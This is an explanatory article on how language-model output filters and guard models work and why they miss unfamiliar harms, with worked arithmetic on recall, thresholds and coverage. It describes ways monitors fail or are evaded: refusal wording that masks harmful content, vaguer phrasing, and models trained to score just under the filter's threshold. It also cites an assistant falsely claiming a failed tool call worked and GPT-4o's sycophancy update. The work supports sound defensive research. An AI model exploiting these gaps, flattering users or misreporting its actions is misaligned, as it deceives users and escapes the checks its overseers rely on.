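# Why Output Filters Trained on Known Failures Can Miss New Ones, and What Coverage Means for a Safety Classifier

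## What does an output filter do, and how is it trained?

An output filter is a classifier that sits between a language model and its user. It scores the model's text for harm and blocks or flags the text when the score is too high. Developers add filters because, as Google warns them, even a model tuned for safety can produce harmful content. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) calls safety classifiers "a primary layer of defense".

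Most of these filters learn from examples. A developer collects texts, labels each one safe or unsafe, and trains the classifier until its labels match the developer's. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* that developers will always fail to anticipate some inputs and failures, and that unusual situations can fool the classifier. How much this matters depends on what the filter takes as input, what its examples contain, and how many false alarms its operator will accept.

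### One response on its way to the user

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which cleaning products are dangerous to store together. Before the chatbot's answer appears on the screen, the system sends it to the output filter, often along with the question. The filter is usually a guard model, a language model that developers have fine-tuned (trained further) to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe.

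*ShieldGemma* (2024), a report from a team at Google on its guard models, shows where the score comes from. The guard model receives the question, the response and one written principle, such as a ban on hate speech, and must say whether the response violates the principle. Its reply starts with "Yes" or "No". With the settings the team used in its tests, the score is

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)),

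where P is the probability that the guard model gives to each word. If "Yes" gets 0.06 and "No" gets 0.90, the score is about 0.06. The team put the question separately for each type of harm and took the highest score as the overall result.

The system then compares the score with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the answer about cleaning products goes through. If the answer had scored 0.8, the user would have seen a canned apology instead. The operator chooses the threshold and can change it without retraining the filter. The threshold can also vary by subject. *PGuard* (2026) describes a recent filter with a separate threshold for each category of harm.

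### What the filter reads

Some filters read only the prompt. They can stop a request before the model starts writing, but the prompt doesn't determine the answer, and an alarming question may get a good reply. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Meta's first guard model, treats classifying prompts and classifying responses as separate tasks because users mostly ask for information and chatbots mostly supply it. The same guard model does both, with different instructions for each.

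A filter that reads the finished response has all the evidence, but its decision comes late. Chatbots usually display text as they write it, so the operator must either hold back the whole answer or let the user read it before the filter has checked it. Streaming filters avoid this by scoring the response while the model is still writing. In the procedure *FreoStream* (2026) defines, the filter checks the prompt and everything written so far after each new token, and the system either continues or blocks. According to *FreoStream*, the filter blocks some sensitive but harmless answers and misses some jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent) because it cannot see what comes next. *SentGuard* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the filter checks whole sentences and the system releases only those that pass.

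Streaming also complicates training, because the label usually belongs to the whole conversation. If two responses share a harmless opening and one later turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for that opening towards 0.5, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. For a filter built at Anthropic, they addressed this by giving most weight in training to the tokens where the score is already high. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word would not get a whole response flagged.

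The Anthropic filter reads the whole exchange and scores the response together with its prompt, because some responses look harmful only when read with the prompt. Because of the extra context, the first version took about 50% more computation than the pair of separate prompt and response filters it replaced.

Another design uses less computation by reading the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for every token, instead of the text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes activation probes, which are small classifiers trained on these numbers. The simplest probe multiplies each token's activations by learned weights, averages the results over all the tokens, and compares the average with a threshold. The paper's probes monitor only prompts, while Anthropic's probe also monitors the response. Since the model has already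 computed the activations, a probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on a mid-sized model, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate guard model.

Operators often combine the two. In Anthropic's production system, a probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger, better classifier, and a weighted sum of both scores determines the final decision. Many false alarms are acceptable at the probe stage because each one only triggers a second check. But a harmful response that the probe misses never reaches the larger classifier.

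### Where the examples come from

Training data starts with a written policy that lists the categories of harm and defines, for each, which text is acceptable and which is not. Inan and colleagues used six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, illegal weapons, controlled substances, and suicide and self-harm. They took prompts from a collection published by Anthropic and had a Llama model write both cooperative and refusing responses. An in-house red team, whose job is to make systems fail on purpose, then labelled 13,997 pairs of prompt and response.

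Those pairs were spread unevenly across categories. The red team put 4,292 responses under criminal planning and 96 under suicide and self-harm. The developers set aside a quarter of the data for evaluation, which left about 70 unsafe responses to train Llama Guard on suicide and self-harm.

Harmful text is rare in ordinary use, so labelling a random sample wastes most of the effort. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used active learning to capture the rare cases for its moderation system. In active learning, an existing model helps choose which items to label. The ShieldGemma team did something similar. They grouped about 134,000 raw examples by similarity and selected 15,000, mostly ones that an earlier model had scored close to 0.5. Three people rated each example, the majority decided the label,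 and 10,500 went into training.

Most of ShieldGemma's raw examples were synthetic, meaning that a language model wrote them to order. Synthetic text has become a standard source of training examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier Anthropic filters that learned from examples a model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports more than 1.19 million samples, some labelled by people and some synthetic. Models with safety training seldom write unsafe responses, so the team got them from a base model, which lacks that training. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels. To keep the filter from relying on surface wording, the team also paired unsafe prompts with similarly worded safe ones, such as a request for bomb-making instructions with a request for instructions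 for making a cake.

Changing the mix of safe and unsafe training examples also changes the rule that the filter applies, even if the developer doesn't intend it. When the Qwen team doubled the share of safe examples in a balanced training set, the resulting filter moved some borderline items from unsafe to safe, although the team hadn't changed the policy.

A filter can also work from a written policy instead of learning the rule from examples. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models receive the policy each time they classify something and reason about how it applies, so an operator can change the policy without retraining. But OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that the reasoning takes too much time and computing power to run on everything. OpenAI itself uses small conventional classifiers, trained on examples, to select the content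 that its reasoning model reviews.

### Counting the mistakes

A filter can release a harmful response or block a harmless one. The invented figures below show one filter at three thresholds, applied to 10,000 responses, 100 of them harmful.

| Threshold | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, released | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, released | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97 | 3 | 495 | 9,405 | 97% | 5% |
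| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 99 | 9,801 | 90% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 10 | 9,890 | 70% | 0.1% |

Recall is the share of harmful responses that the filter flags, and one minus recall is the miss rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags. Each row of the table shows recall and the false-positive rate at one possible threshold, and the pair at the threshold in use is the filter's operating point. In lower rows, the filter flags fewer harmless responses but misses more harmful ones.

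Researchers often report a single figure for all thresholds, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A filter that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks perfectly has an AUROC of 1. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate and joining the three rows with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.98, but at the strictest threshold the same filter misses 30 harmful responses in 100. AUROC measures how well a filter ranks responses, so an operator cannot tell from it how much harm gets through on a given day.

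Harmful responses in real traffic are usually much rarer than one in a hundred. Suppose there are 100 in a million. A filter with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would catch 90 of them and block 9,999 harmless responses, about 111 for every correct block. A filter with 70% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate would catch 70 and block about 1,000 harmless responses. Few companies would accept a 1% false-positive rate in a filter that refuses users outright, so they push the rate much lower.

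Published thresholds are consistent with this arithmetic. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the filter would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In a month's trial, the final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents this as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the figure includes all refused queries, so the true false-positive rate could be slightly lower. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds that minimised a weighted sum of errors. Because attacks are rare, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack.

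Feng and colleagues fix the false-positive rate first and then measure recall. They choose a threshold t so that the score S(x) exceeds t for only 1% of safe conversations x of the familiar kind. Recall is then the share of unsafe conversations with S(x) > t. One of their guard models reached 90.8% recall on unsafe conversations from the same source as its training data. A model trained only to follow instructions, which they asked to rate each conversation against written rules, reached 50.1%. At a low false-positive rate, a few severe errors on safe conversations can greatly reduce recall. The instruction-following model had rated a few safe conversations as very unsafe, and avoiding false alarms on them meant raising the threshold so far that the filter missed about half the unsafe conversations.

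Current filters can do well on clear-cut cases. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems, and the best detected 93–96% of harmful content at comparatively low false-positive rates. However, its prompt set excludes borderline material, and its response set was built to match. Each set has only 300 harmless items, so one false alarm adds a third of a percentage point to the measured false-positive rate, which is too coarse to check a target of 0.1%.

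### When use differs from training

All these rates describe the kind of text used to measure them. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or tune a filter and the data it processes in use. Users may switch languages, or paste in whole code repositories instead of typing one question. The operator may also put a new model behind the filter that writes differently. Both recall and the false-positive rate can then change, even if the classifier's weights stay the same.

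Many differences from the training data do no damage. For example, a filter that has seen no recipes for lentil soup will probably still pass one. An item is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs from the training data in a way that matters to the classifier's decision. One example is an assistant telling a user that it sent an email when the sending failed. The reply is polite and contains no violence, sex, drugs or weapons. It is harmful because it misreports what happened, and none of Llama Guard's six categories covers that.

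OpenAI's account of conventional classifiers explains why such a case might be hard. The classifier is never given the policy that the labellers applied. It learns only what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones, and this knowledge doesn't change until someone retrains the classifier. It follows that a filter fixed at training time catches only what resembles its training data.

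## Why would a filter miss harmful output unlike its training examples?

The argument that it would has four steps.

1. Training settles how the classifier scores text that resembles its examples and leaves the rest open.
2. A language model can produce harmful text that resembles none of the examples.
3. The classifier gives that text a score anyway. The score depends on the features that happened to separate safe from unsafe examples in training.
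4. Some harmful text lacks the features of the unsafe examples, so the filter scores it as safe.

We can conclude from this argument that misses can happen, but not how many to expect. Unfamiliar harmful output often has familiar warning signs, so a filter may still recognize a threat written in new slang.

### What training leaves open

Imagine a classifier with only two features. Feature a is 1 if a response contains violent language, and feature b is 1 if it misreports what a tool did. The score is

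score = σ(c + w_a·a + w_b·b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts c and the two weights. For each example, the standard method changes w_b in proportion to b times the error in the score. If every training example has b = 0, w_b never moves. Suppose it starts at zero, and training ends with c = −4 and w_a = 8. A violent response then scores 0.98 and a harmless one 0.02. A false report about a tool also scores 0.02, and a million more examples of violence wouldn't change that.

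Features in real guard models are less separate than this, so training on one pattern also changes the scores of others. The training examples therefore affect how the filter scores text unlike them, but training never penalises a wrong score on such text, because the training set contains none of it.

Feng and colleagues give a realistic case in MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), their benchmark for unfamiliar failures. They deliberately left certain kinds of failure out of the training data for their guard models. In one test conversation, a user asks an assistant to add "buy groceries" to a to-do list. The function call fails, but the assistant tells the user that it worked. The guard model missed nearly all conversations of this kind. In its training data, function calls always succeeded and those conversations were labeled safe. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model had learned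 to treat all function calls as safe, though they did not measure this.

### Features that happened to work

Developers rarely choose the features a guard model relies on, and the way they collect examples can teach it a misleading one. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined WildGuardMix, a public training set for guard models. It contains 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, including 10,651 refusals, all labeled harmless. Dataset builders often get their safe responses from models with safety training, which tend to refuse. A guard model can therefore treat the wording of a refusal as proof of safety without losing accuracy on the training data. Outside that data, a response can contain both refusal wording and harmful content, and the guard model may miss the harm.

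The team measured how often refusal wording changed a guard's verdict to harmless while the harmful content stayed the same. For WildGuard, which was trained on WildGuardMix, at least one of three refusal wordings changed the verdict on 37.7% of harmful test responses, compared with 0.7% for neutral wording that refused nothing. For two guards trained on data derived from another collection, Aegis2, the refusal rates were 5.6% and 4.9%, close to their rates for neutral wording. Safe text in Aegis2 takes many forms, because its builders added 5,200 safe responses that offer alternatives, explain the danger or change the subject.

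This comparison is only suggestive because the guards also differ in size and design. More convincing evidence comes from seven guards in which the team switched off a small set of components associated with the shortcut. The average rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while performance on unmodified responses hardly changed.

A guard can similarly miss a harmful request because its wording is less explicit. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested monitors on 647 harmful requests, each written in three versions that had the same aim but stated it more or less openly. All four text guards flagged more requests as the wording became more explicit. Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of the least explicit versions and 94% of the most explicit ones.

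To test whether explicitness itself caused this, Karne changed the activations of one guard, Qwen3Guard, without changing the text. Among requests that the chatbot would have answered, adding the average difference in activations between the least and most explicit versions raised the share flagged from 26% to 100%. A difference computed only from harmless requests had nearly the same effect, so the guard was responding partly to a property that harmless text can also have. These guards classify requests, so the figures aren't miss rates for output filters, which would also have the answer as input.

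A score near zero is poor evidence that a guard model was trained on anything like the text it scored. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) covers nine guard models on 12 benchmarks and reports that they tend to be overconfident, with limited robustness when the responses come from different types of model. Unfamiliar text may therefore not get even a middling score, so a slightly lower threshold may not catch it.

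### What a pretrained model already knows

The main reply to this argument is that a guard model has already learned what lies, threats and bribes are from large amounts of text before fine-tuning on safety labels. Fine-tuning may only have to connect this knowledge to the word "unsafe". A new kind of harm can then resemble the training examples in the model's learned features, even if they share few words.

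In an early study, *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) measured how much accuracy various models lost on seven language datasets when the test text differed from the training text. Pretrained models such as BERT lost substantially less than earlier kinds, including models that only count words. But these were general language tasks, and the pretrained models were far smaller than today's.

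*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) tests this more directly. They trained two versions of a small prompt filter on WildGuardMix, one on the full dataset and one without four randomly chosen topics. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful.

| Topic | F1, topic in training | F1, topic left out |
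|---|---|---|
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

Leaving out the examples made almost no difference for three of the four topics. This may be because the remaining data still included topics such as cyberattacks, toxic language and misinformation that causes material harm, which probably share features with the missing ones. Copyright, the fourth topic, has no obviously similar topic in the remaining data, and a request to reproduce a novel doesn't sound dangerous.

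Shared vocabulary can't account for everything the filter learned. Islam and Surdeanu also trained it on the AEGIS2.0 dataset and tested it on another, WildGuardMix. For each test prompt, they found the training prompt with the most similar wording and divided the number of words the two shared by the total number of distinct words across both. The result was below 0.3 for about 93% of the test prompts. Even so, the largest version of the filter reached an F1 of 79.0, compared with 87.7 when trained on WildGuardMix itself.

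A filter that consults a written policy may not need examples of a new category. *CourtGuard* (2026) replaced its safety policy with Wikipedia's policy on vandalism and judged vandalism with 90% accuracy without fine-tuning. Because that policy already existed, the result is evidence that a model can apply a new definition of harm, but little evidence that it can recognize harm nobody has defined.

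Fine-tuning can also distort the features a model learned in pretraining. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) compares it with linear probing, which freezes those features and trains only a final layer. Fine-tuning does better on data like the training set but can do worse on data far from it. The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning changes the features of familiar inputs more than those of unfamiliar ones. The final layer learns to use the changed features, so it may work poorly on unfamiliar inputs.

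Image filters show a similar problem. *SafeVision* (2025) tested several on eight categories absent from its own filter's training set, including gambling, guns and cults. Each model received a policy and four demonstrations in text. Specialised filters did much worse than general models that can read images, which suggests that specialising had made them worse at handling new categories. The paper's own filter, also called SafeVision, is specialised too, yet it roughly matched the general models. The paper attributes this to the varied questions and answers in the filter's training data, so the loss seems avoidable.

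In MOOD, Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of one of their guard models and found that familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Extreme sycophancy lay along the same line, although the guard had never trained on it, while conversations about function calls and insecure code lay far from it. They think a guard's features can fail to preserve distinctions that didn't matter in training. Larger guards did better on unfamiliar failures, and more varied training data helped with some of these failures.

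The reply therefore corrects the argument but doesn't refute it. A filter may catch harm described in words that weren't in its training examples, but it may also miss harm described in ordinary words if its features don't separate that harm from safe text. A developer can't tell whether the filter will catch or miss the harm just by comparing the wording of two responses.

### New inputs, new states and new outputs

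A failure can be unfamiliar in three ways. A user can send a new kind of input, the model can be in a new internal state (for instance, because an update gave it a tendency its developers didn't intend), or the model can produce a new kind of output.

A filter that reads only text computes a score S(x, y) from the prompt x and the response y, without access to the model's internal state. If one model makes an honest mistake and another deceives its user on purpose, but both exchanges contain exactly the same words, the filter must give both the same score. A new internal state can therefore raise the miss rate only if it leads the model to write unfamiliar text, or familiar text that now causes harm not visible in the text.

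An unfamiliar prompt may cause a filter no trouble. If the prompt draws out an ordinary insult, a filter that reads only responses will score the insult as usual, but the unfamiliar prompt can change the score of a filter that reads both. MOOD has separate test sets for unfamiliar prompts and for unfamiliar responses to familiar prompts. Its unfamiliar prompts often come with unfamiliar misbehaviour too, as in the conversations about function calls, so comparing the two sets doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt.

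Harm can be impossible to detect from the output's text alone. For example, a false report about a tool, such as "I've added the task to your list", reads the same as a true one. If the filter receives only that sentence, no amount of training will help, and the operator has to give it the tool's log as well. In the to-do list case, however, the conversation included the failed call, so the guard had the evidence but misjudged it.

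Harm can also build up over many exchanges. A chatbot might encourage someone's unfounded suspicions a little in each reply, and each reply might pass as ordinary sympathy. A filter that scores one exchange at a time can't detect a pattern that only shows across several.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty, can do harm in this gradual way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update over April 24 and 25, 2025, and by Sunday, April 27, had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

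The problem arose in training, where the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the episode, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

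Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results. Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and said it would treat such problems as grounds for stopping a launch.

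This account concerns tests before release, and OpenAI gives no figures for how any output filter scored the responses. But the account does support the second step of the argument, because a change in training produced harmful responses of a kind that the existing checks didn't track, without any attack or strange new prompt.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. A company can know about a kind of failure and still have no examples of it in the relevant data. Even without examples, a filter can catch some cases. A MOOD guard that had never trained on sycophancy still caught about half of the extreme ones.

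### How recall can fall while the filter stays the same

An update that makes the model safer can also change a filter's measured performance. Suppose a model produces 100 harmful outputs a day. Ninety are of familiar kinds, and the filter catches 95% of them. Ten are of unfamiliar kinds, and it catches 10% of them. On average, it misses 4.5 familiar outputs and 9 unfamiliar ones.

The developer then gives the model more safety training. This cuts the familiar outputs from 90 to 9 but doesn't reduce the unfamiliar ones, because the developer has no examples of them to use in this training either.

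| | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Missed by the filter | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 90 | 10 | 13.5 | 86.5% |
| After safety training | 9 | 10 | 9.45 | 50.3% |

Recall has fallen to about half, although nobody has touched the filter and it is as good as before at catching each kind of harm. Overall recall is an average of the two rates:

recall = 0.95f + 0.10(1 − f),

where f is the familiar share of the harmful outputs. Safety training reduced f from 0.90 to 0.47.

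Users are better off because fewer harmful outputs reach them. But someone who judged the filter only by its recall on current outputs would think it had broken, while testing it on an old collection of familiar outputs would still show 95% recall and no sign of a change.

The outcome depends on whether the update also adds unfamiliar harmful outputs. If these rose from 10 to more than 14.5 a day, more harmful outputs would get through the filter than before, despite the cut in familiar ones.

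The example assumes that safety training and the filter handle the same kinds of harm well. Karne's results suggest that this assumption is realistic, at least for monitors that read prompts. Each monitor's threshold allowed it to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. For each request, Karne drew eight responses from Google's open model Gemma 4 31B and counted the request as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 340 of the least explicit requests and refused 307.

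| Guard | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |

Every guard did better on the requests that the model would have refused anyway than on those it answered. The gap varied a lot, and for gpt-oss-safeguard it was small at this level of explicitness. AUROC was a poor indicator of how many harmful requests a guard would miss. Qwen3Guard had an AUROC of 0.85 on these requests, but at the chosen threshold it missed about three quarters of those that the model answered.

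### Training a model to pass its filter

A developer can also train the model against the filter by rewarding responses that get through. In the example above, the filter flagged 86.5 of the 100 harmful outputs and missed 13.5. Suppose training removes 90% of the flagged outputs and none of the missed ones. Recall drops to 39%, because only 8.65 flagged outputs remain, and 13.5 harmful outputs still reach users. The reward came only from the filter, so the training contained no information about the harm that the filter misses.

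Ball and Haupt (2025) argue in *Don't Walk the Line* that tuning a model to avoid the filter often moves its output towards the decision boundary, where the score equals the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a response that scores 0.6 needs only a small change to score 0.45 and pass. When the reward depends only on passing, lowering the score further earns nothing more, so more of the model's responses end up near the threshold, where the filter's classifications are least certain.

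Ball and Haupt calculate the expected loss from this uncertainty. Let t be the probability that a response is unsafe, and assume for now that the filter estimates it correctly. If the filter releases the response, the expected loss is t, counting one unit for each harmful response released. If the filter blocks it, the expected loss is λ(1 − t), where λ is the loss from blocking a harmless response. With λ = 1 and a filter that picks the option with the lower expected loss, that loss is 0.05 when t is 0.05 or 0.95, and 0.45 when t is 0.45 or 0.55. The expected loss is therefore highest near the threshold.

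Their alternative, Boundary Guidance, rewards the model for staying away from the boundary on either side. With u as a separate model's rating of how useful the response is, the reward is

R = u − t if t < 0.5, and R = u + t if t ≥ 0.5.

Obviously harmless responses earn a high reward, and so do obviously harmful ones, because the filter reliably blocks them.

Ball and Haupt applied this to four open models, with Llama Guard 2 as the filter. The 7,880 training prompts were a mix of jailbreaks, ordinary instructions and harmful questions. GPT-4.1 then rated the results on 1,000 new prompts before and after tuning, with the filter in place both times. It scored harmfulness from 0 to 3 and helpfulness from 1 to 4.

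| Model | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | 2.13 | 2.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | 2.72 | 2.75 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | 2.63 | 2.66 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | 2.77 | 2.71 |

Harmfulness fell for all four models. Helpfulness rose slightly for three and fell for Qwen2.5 14B, but that loss and the gain for Qwen2.5 7B were too small to distinguish from chance. The helpfulness results are less stable than the table suggests. When Ball and Haupt had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate a version of the method that leaves out u, harmfulness again fell for all four models, but helpfulness fell for three. Each result comes from a single training run. The comparison is with untuned models, so it doesn't measure how far ordinary tuning would have pushed responses towards the boundary.

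In one variant, when a prompt was unsafe, Ball and Haupt rewarded responses that the filter scored as more unsafe, expecting the filter to catch them more easily. The filter did block 305 responses from Qwen2.5 14B, up from 33. But that model's harmfulness score still rose from 0.14 to 0.27, because the model refused less often and the filter missed some of the more explicit answers.

Boundary Guidance also depends on the filter being right when it is confident. If an unfamiliar kind of harmful response scores 0.02, it earns the reward of an almost perfectly safe one. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that a tuned model might then produce more such responses. They used strong outside models as judges partly to catch these cases, but the judges can catch only the kinds of harm that the test prompts bring out.

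## What does it mean to say that a safety classifier covers a risk?

Suppose a developer's policy lists ten categories of harm, and the filter's training data has examples of eight of them. The filter catches 95% of the harmful responses in those eight categories and 10% of those in each of the other two, which together account for 30% of all harmful responses. The developer can truthfully report that the training data covers 80% of the policy's categories. But the filter catches only 69.5% of all harmful responses (0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 10%), and only 10% of those in the two categories missing from its training data.

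"Coverage" has other meanings too. Suppose every harmful response in the eight categories resembles a training example, and half of those in the other two happen to as well. Suppose also that a mathematical proof shows the filter would flag 90% of a region built around known harmful examples, and that the tests use only the languages that 60% of users write in.

| What the developer counts | Figure for this filter |
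|---|---|
| Policy categories with training examples | 80% |
| Harmful responses that resemble a training example | 85% |
| Harmful responses that the filter flags | 69.5% |
| The same, in the worst category | 10% |
| Region around known harmful examples that the filter provably flags | 90% |
| Users whose language the tests include | 60% |

A high figure in one row doesn't guarantee a high figure in another. The last row also limits how far the others apply, because if the tests leave out 40% of users, nobody knows whether the recall figures hold for those users.

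### Categories with training examples

Category coverage is the easiest kind to calculate:

category coverage = categories with training examples / all categories in the policy.

A developer can measure category coverage with only the policy and the dataset, and the result shows which categories have no training data. But a category with a few dozen examples counts the same as one with thousands. Llama Guard had full category coverage, although its training data included only about 70 unsafe responses on suicide and self-harm.

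The figure also depends on how the developer divides the categories. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) groups the 12 hazards of an industry benchmark into seven categories for a small classifier. It merges some hazards because there was too little public training data for each one alone. Weapons and violence, for example, are both in a category for physical harm. Merging is a sensible way to train a small classifier, but it can raise category coverage without adding any examples. In the ten-category policy, merging the two empty categories into their neighbours would raise the figure from 80% to 100%, and the filter would miss as much as before.

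Dividing a classifier's categories into subcategories makes gaps in its training data easier to see. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report by the company Astroware AI on its prompt filter, describes 46 written policies, 29 on harmful subjects and 17 on harmless ones, divided into 2,940 subcategories. The developers generated training examples for each subcategory and added more where there were few. They argue that a model prompted for examples of a broad category keeps producing a few typical cases, so how complete the data is depends on how finely the list divides each harm. The list includes a general category for other harmful requests, but someone still has to think of a harm before the model can write examples of it.

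Whether a category appears in the training data is a poor guide to a filter's recall on it. When Islam and Surdeanu left four topics out of training, their filter did noticeably worse on only one of them, copyright. Conversely, a category can appear in the training data but have too few examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports results for chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests. Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data together supplied 14.0% of the training prompts but 38.6% of the test prompts. With a standard training method, the chatbots gave harmful answers to 29.7% of the prompts in these small categories and 16.5% in the larger ones. The small categories may be harder, and a chatbot isn't a filter, but the result is a reason to report how many examples each category has, rather than only whether it has any.

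### Traffic near the training data

A developer can measure coverage without categories by estimating how much of the text that the filter processes resembles something in its training data. This requires a measure of distance between texts. The usual method is to have a language model turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content have embeddings that are close together.

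Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed a coverage metric for image generators. It measures the share of real images that have a generated image nearby. To apply it to a filter, let X₁ to X_N be a sample of real traffic and Y₁ to Y_M the training examples. Then

coverage = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[some Yⱼ lies within NND_k(Xᵢ) of Xᵢ],

where 1[...] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. NND_k(Xᵢ) is the distance from Xᵢ to its k-th nearest neighbour in the rest of the traffic sample. An item counts as covered if a training example is at least as close to it as its k-th nearest neighbour. "Near" therefore means a short distance where traffic is dense and a longer one where it is sparse.

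As a simple example, texts could be points on a line, with traffic at 1, 2, 3, 10 and 11 and training examples at 1.5 and 2.5. With k = 1, each traffic item is at distance 1 from its nearest neighbour in the traffic. The items at 1, 2 and 3 have a training example within that distance and those at 10 and 11 don't, so coverage is 60%.

An earlier metric drew the neighbourhoods around the generated items, which here would be the training examples. If we add one odd training example at 30, its nearest neighbour in the training data is 27.5 away, so its neighbourhood runs from 2.5 to 57.5 and includes the traffic at 10 and 11. The earlier metric would then give 100%. The metric of Naeem and colleagues stays at 60%, because those two items are no closer to a training example than before.

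Even two samples from the same source don't score 100% on this measure. If both samples are large and equal in size, the expected coverage is about 1 − 1/2ᵏ, which is 50% for k = 1 and 96.9% for k = 5, the k that Naeem and colleagues chose. With k = 1, using nine training examples for every traffic item raises the expected coverage from 50% to about 90%, although the two sources match no better. Adding training examples can never lower coverage, so a developer with a million examples and a small traffic sample could report high coverage even of subjects on which the training data is thin.

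Measured coverage also depends on the choice of embedding. Naeem and colleagues found that features from a network trained on ordinary photographs could behave unexpectedly on very different images, such as handwritten digits. An embedding trained on general text might similarly group texts by topic and barely separate them by what the writer wants.

This last problem is one reason a text can be close to the training data and still be misclassified. The metric ignores labels, so a harmful text counts as covered even if its nearest training example is harmless. HaloGuard deliberately creates such neighbours by generating, for each harmful subcategory, harmless prompts with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. Its arson policy lists "accelerant" and "ignition point" as terms used by both would-be arsonists and fire investigators. A filter that judged by distance alone could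 easily confuse their prompts.

Distance from training data works better as a measure for some harms than for others. *HoloAegis* (2026) tested filters that judge a text by its position relative to reference examples. These filters matched guard models with 7 billion parameters on toxicity and beat them on harms whose examples form tight clusters, but did worse where the verdict depends on context. A classifier can also be right about a text that is far from its training data. The metric is therefore more useful for finding traffic that people should review than for estimating how much harm gets through. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of it to flag unfamiliar prompts.

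### Harmful events caught

To estimate how much harm gets through, the developer has to measure recall for each kind of harm and then combine the results. Let r_g be recall on kind g and w_g the share of all harmful events that belong to it. Then

event-weighted recall = Σ_g w_g r_g.

The 69.5% figure weights recall in each category by that category's share of events. The weights can also reflect how bad each event is. If an event in the two missing categories does five times as much damage as an event in the other eight, the missing categories account for 1.5 units of harm (0.3 × 5) for every 0.7 in the others. Severity-weighted recall is then (0.7 × 95% + 1.5 × 10%) / 2.2, or about 37%.

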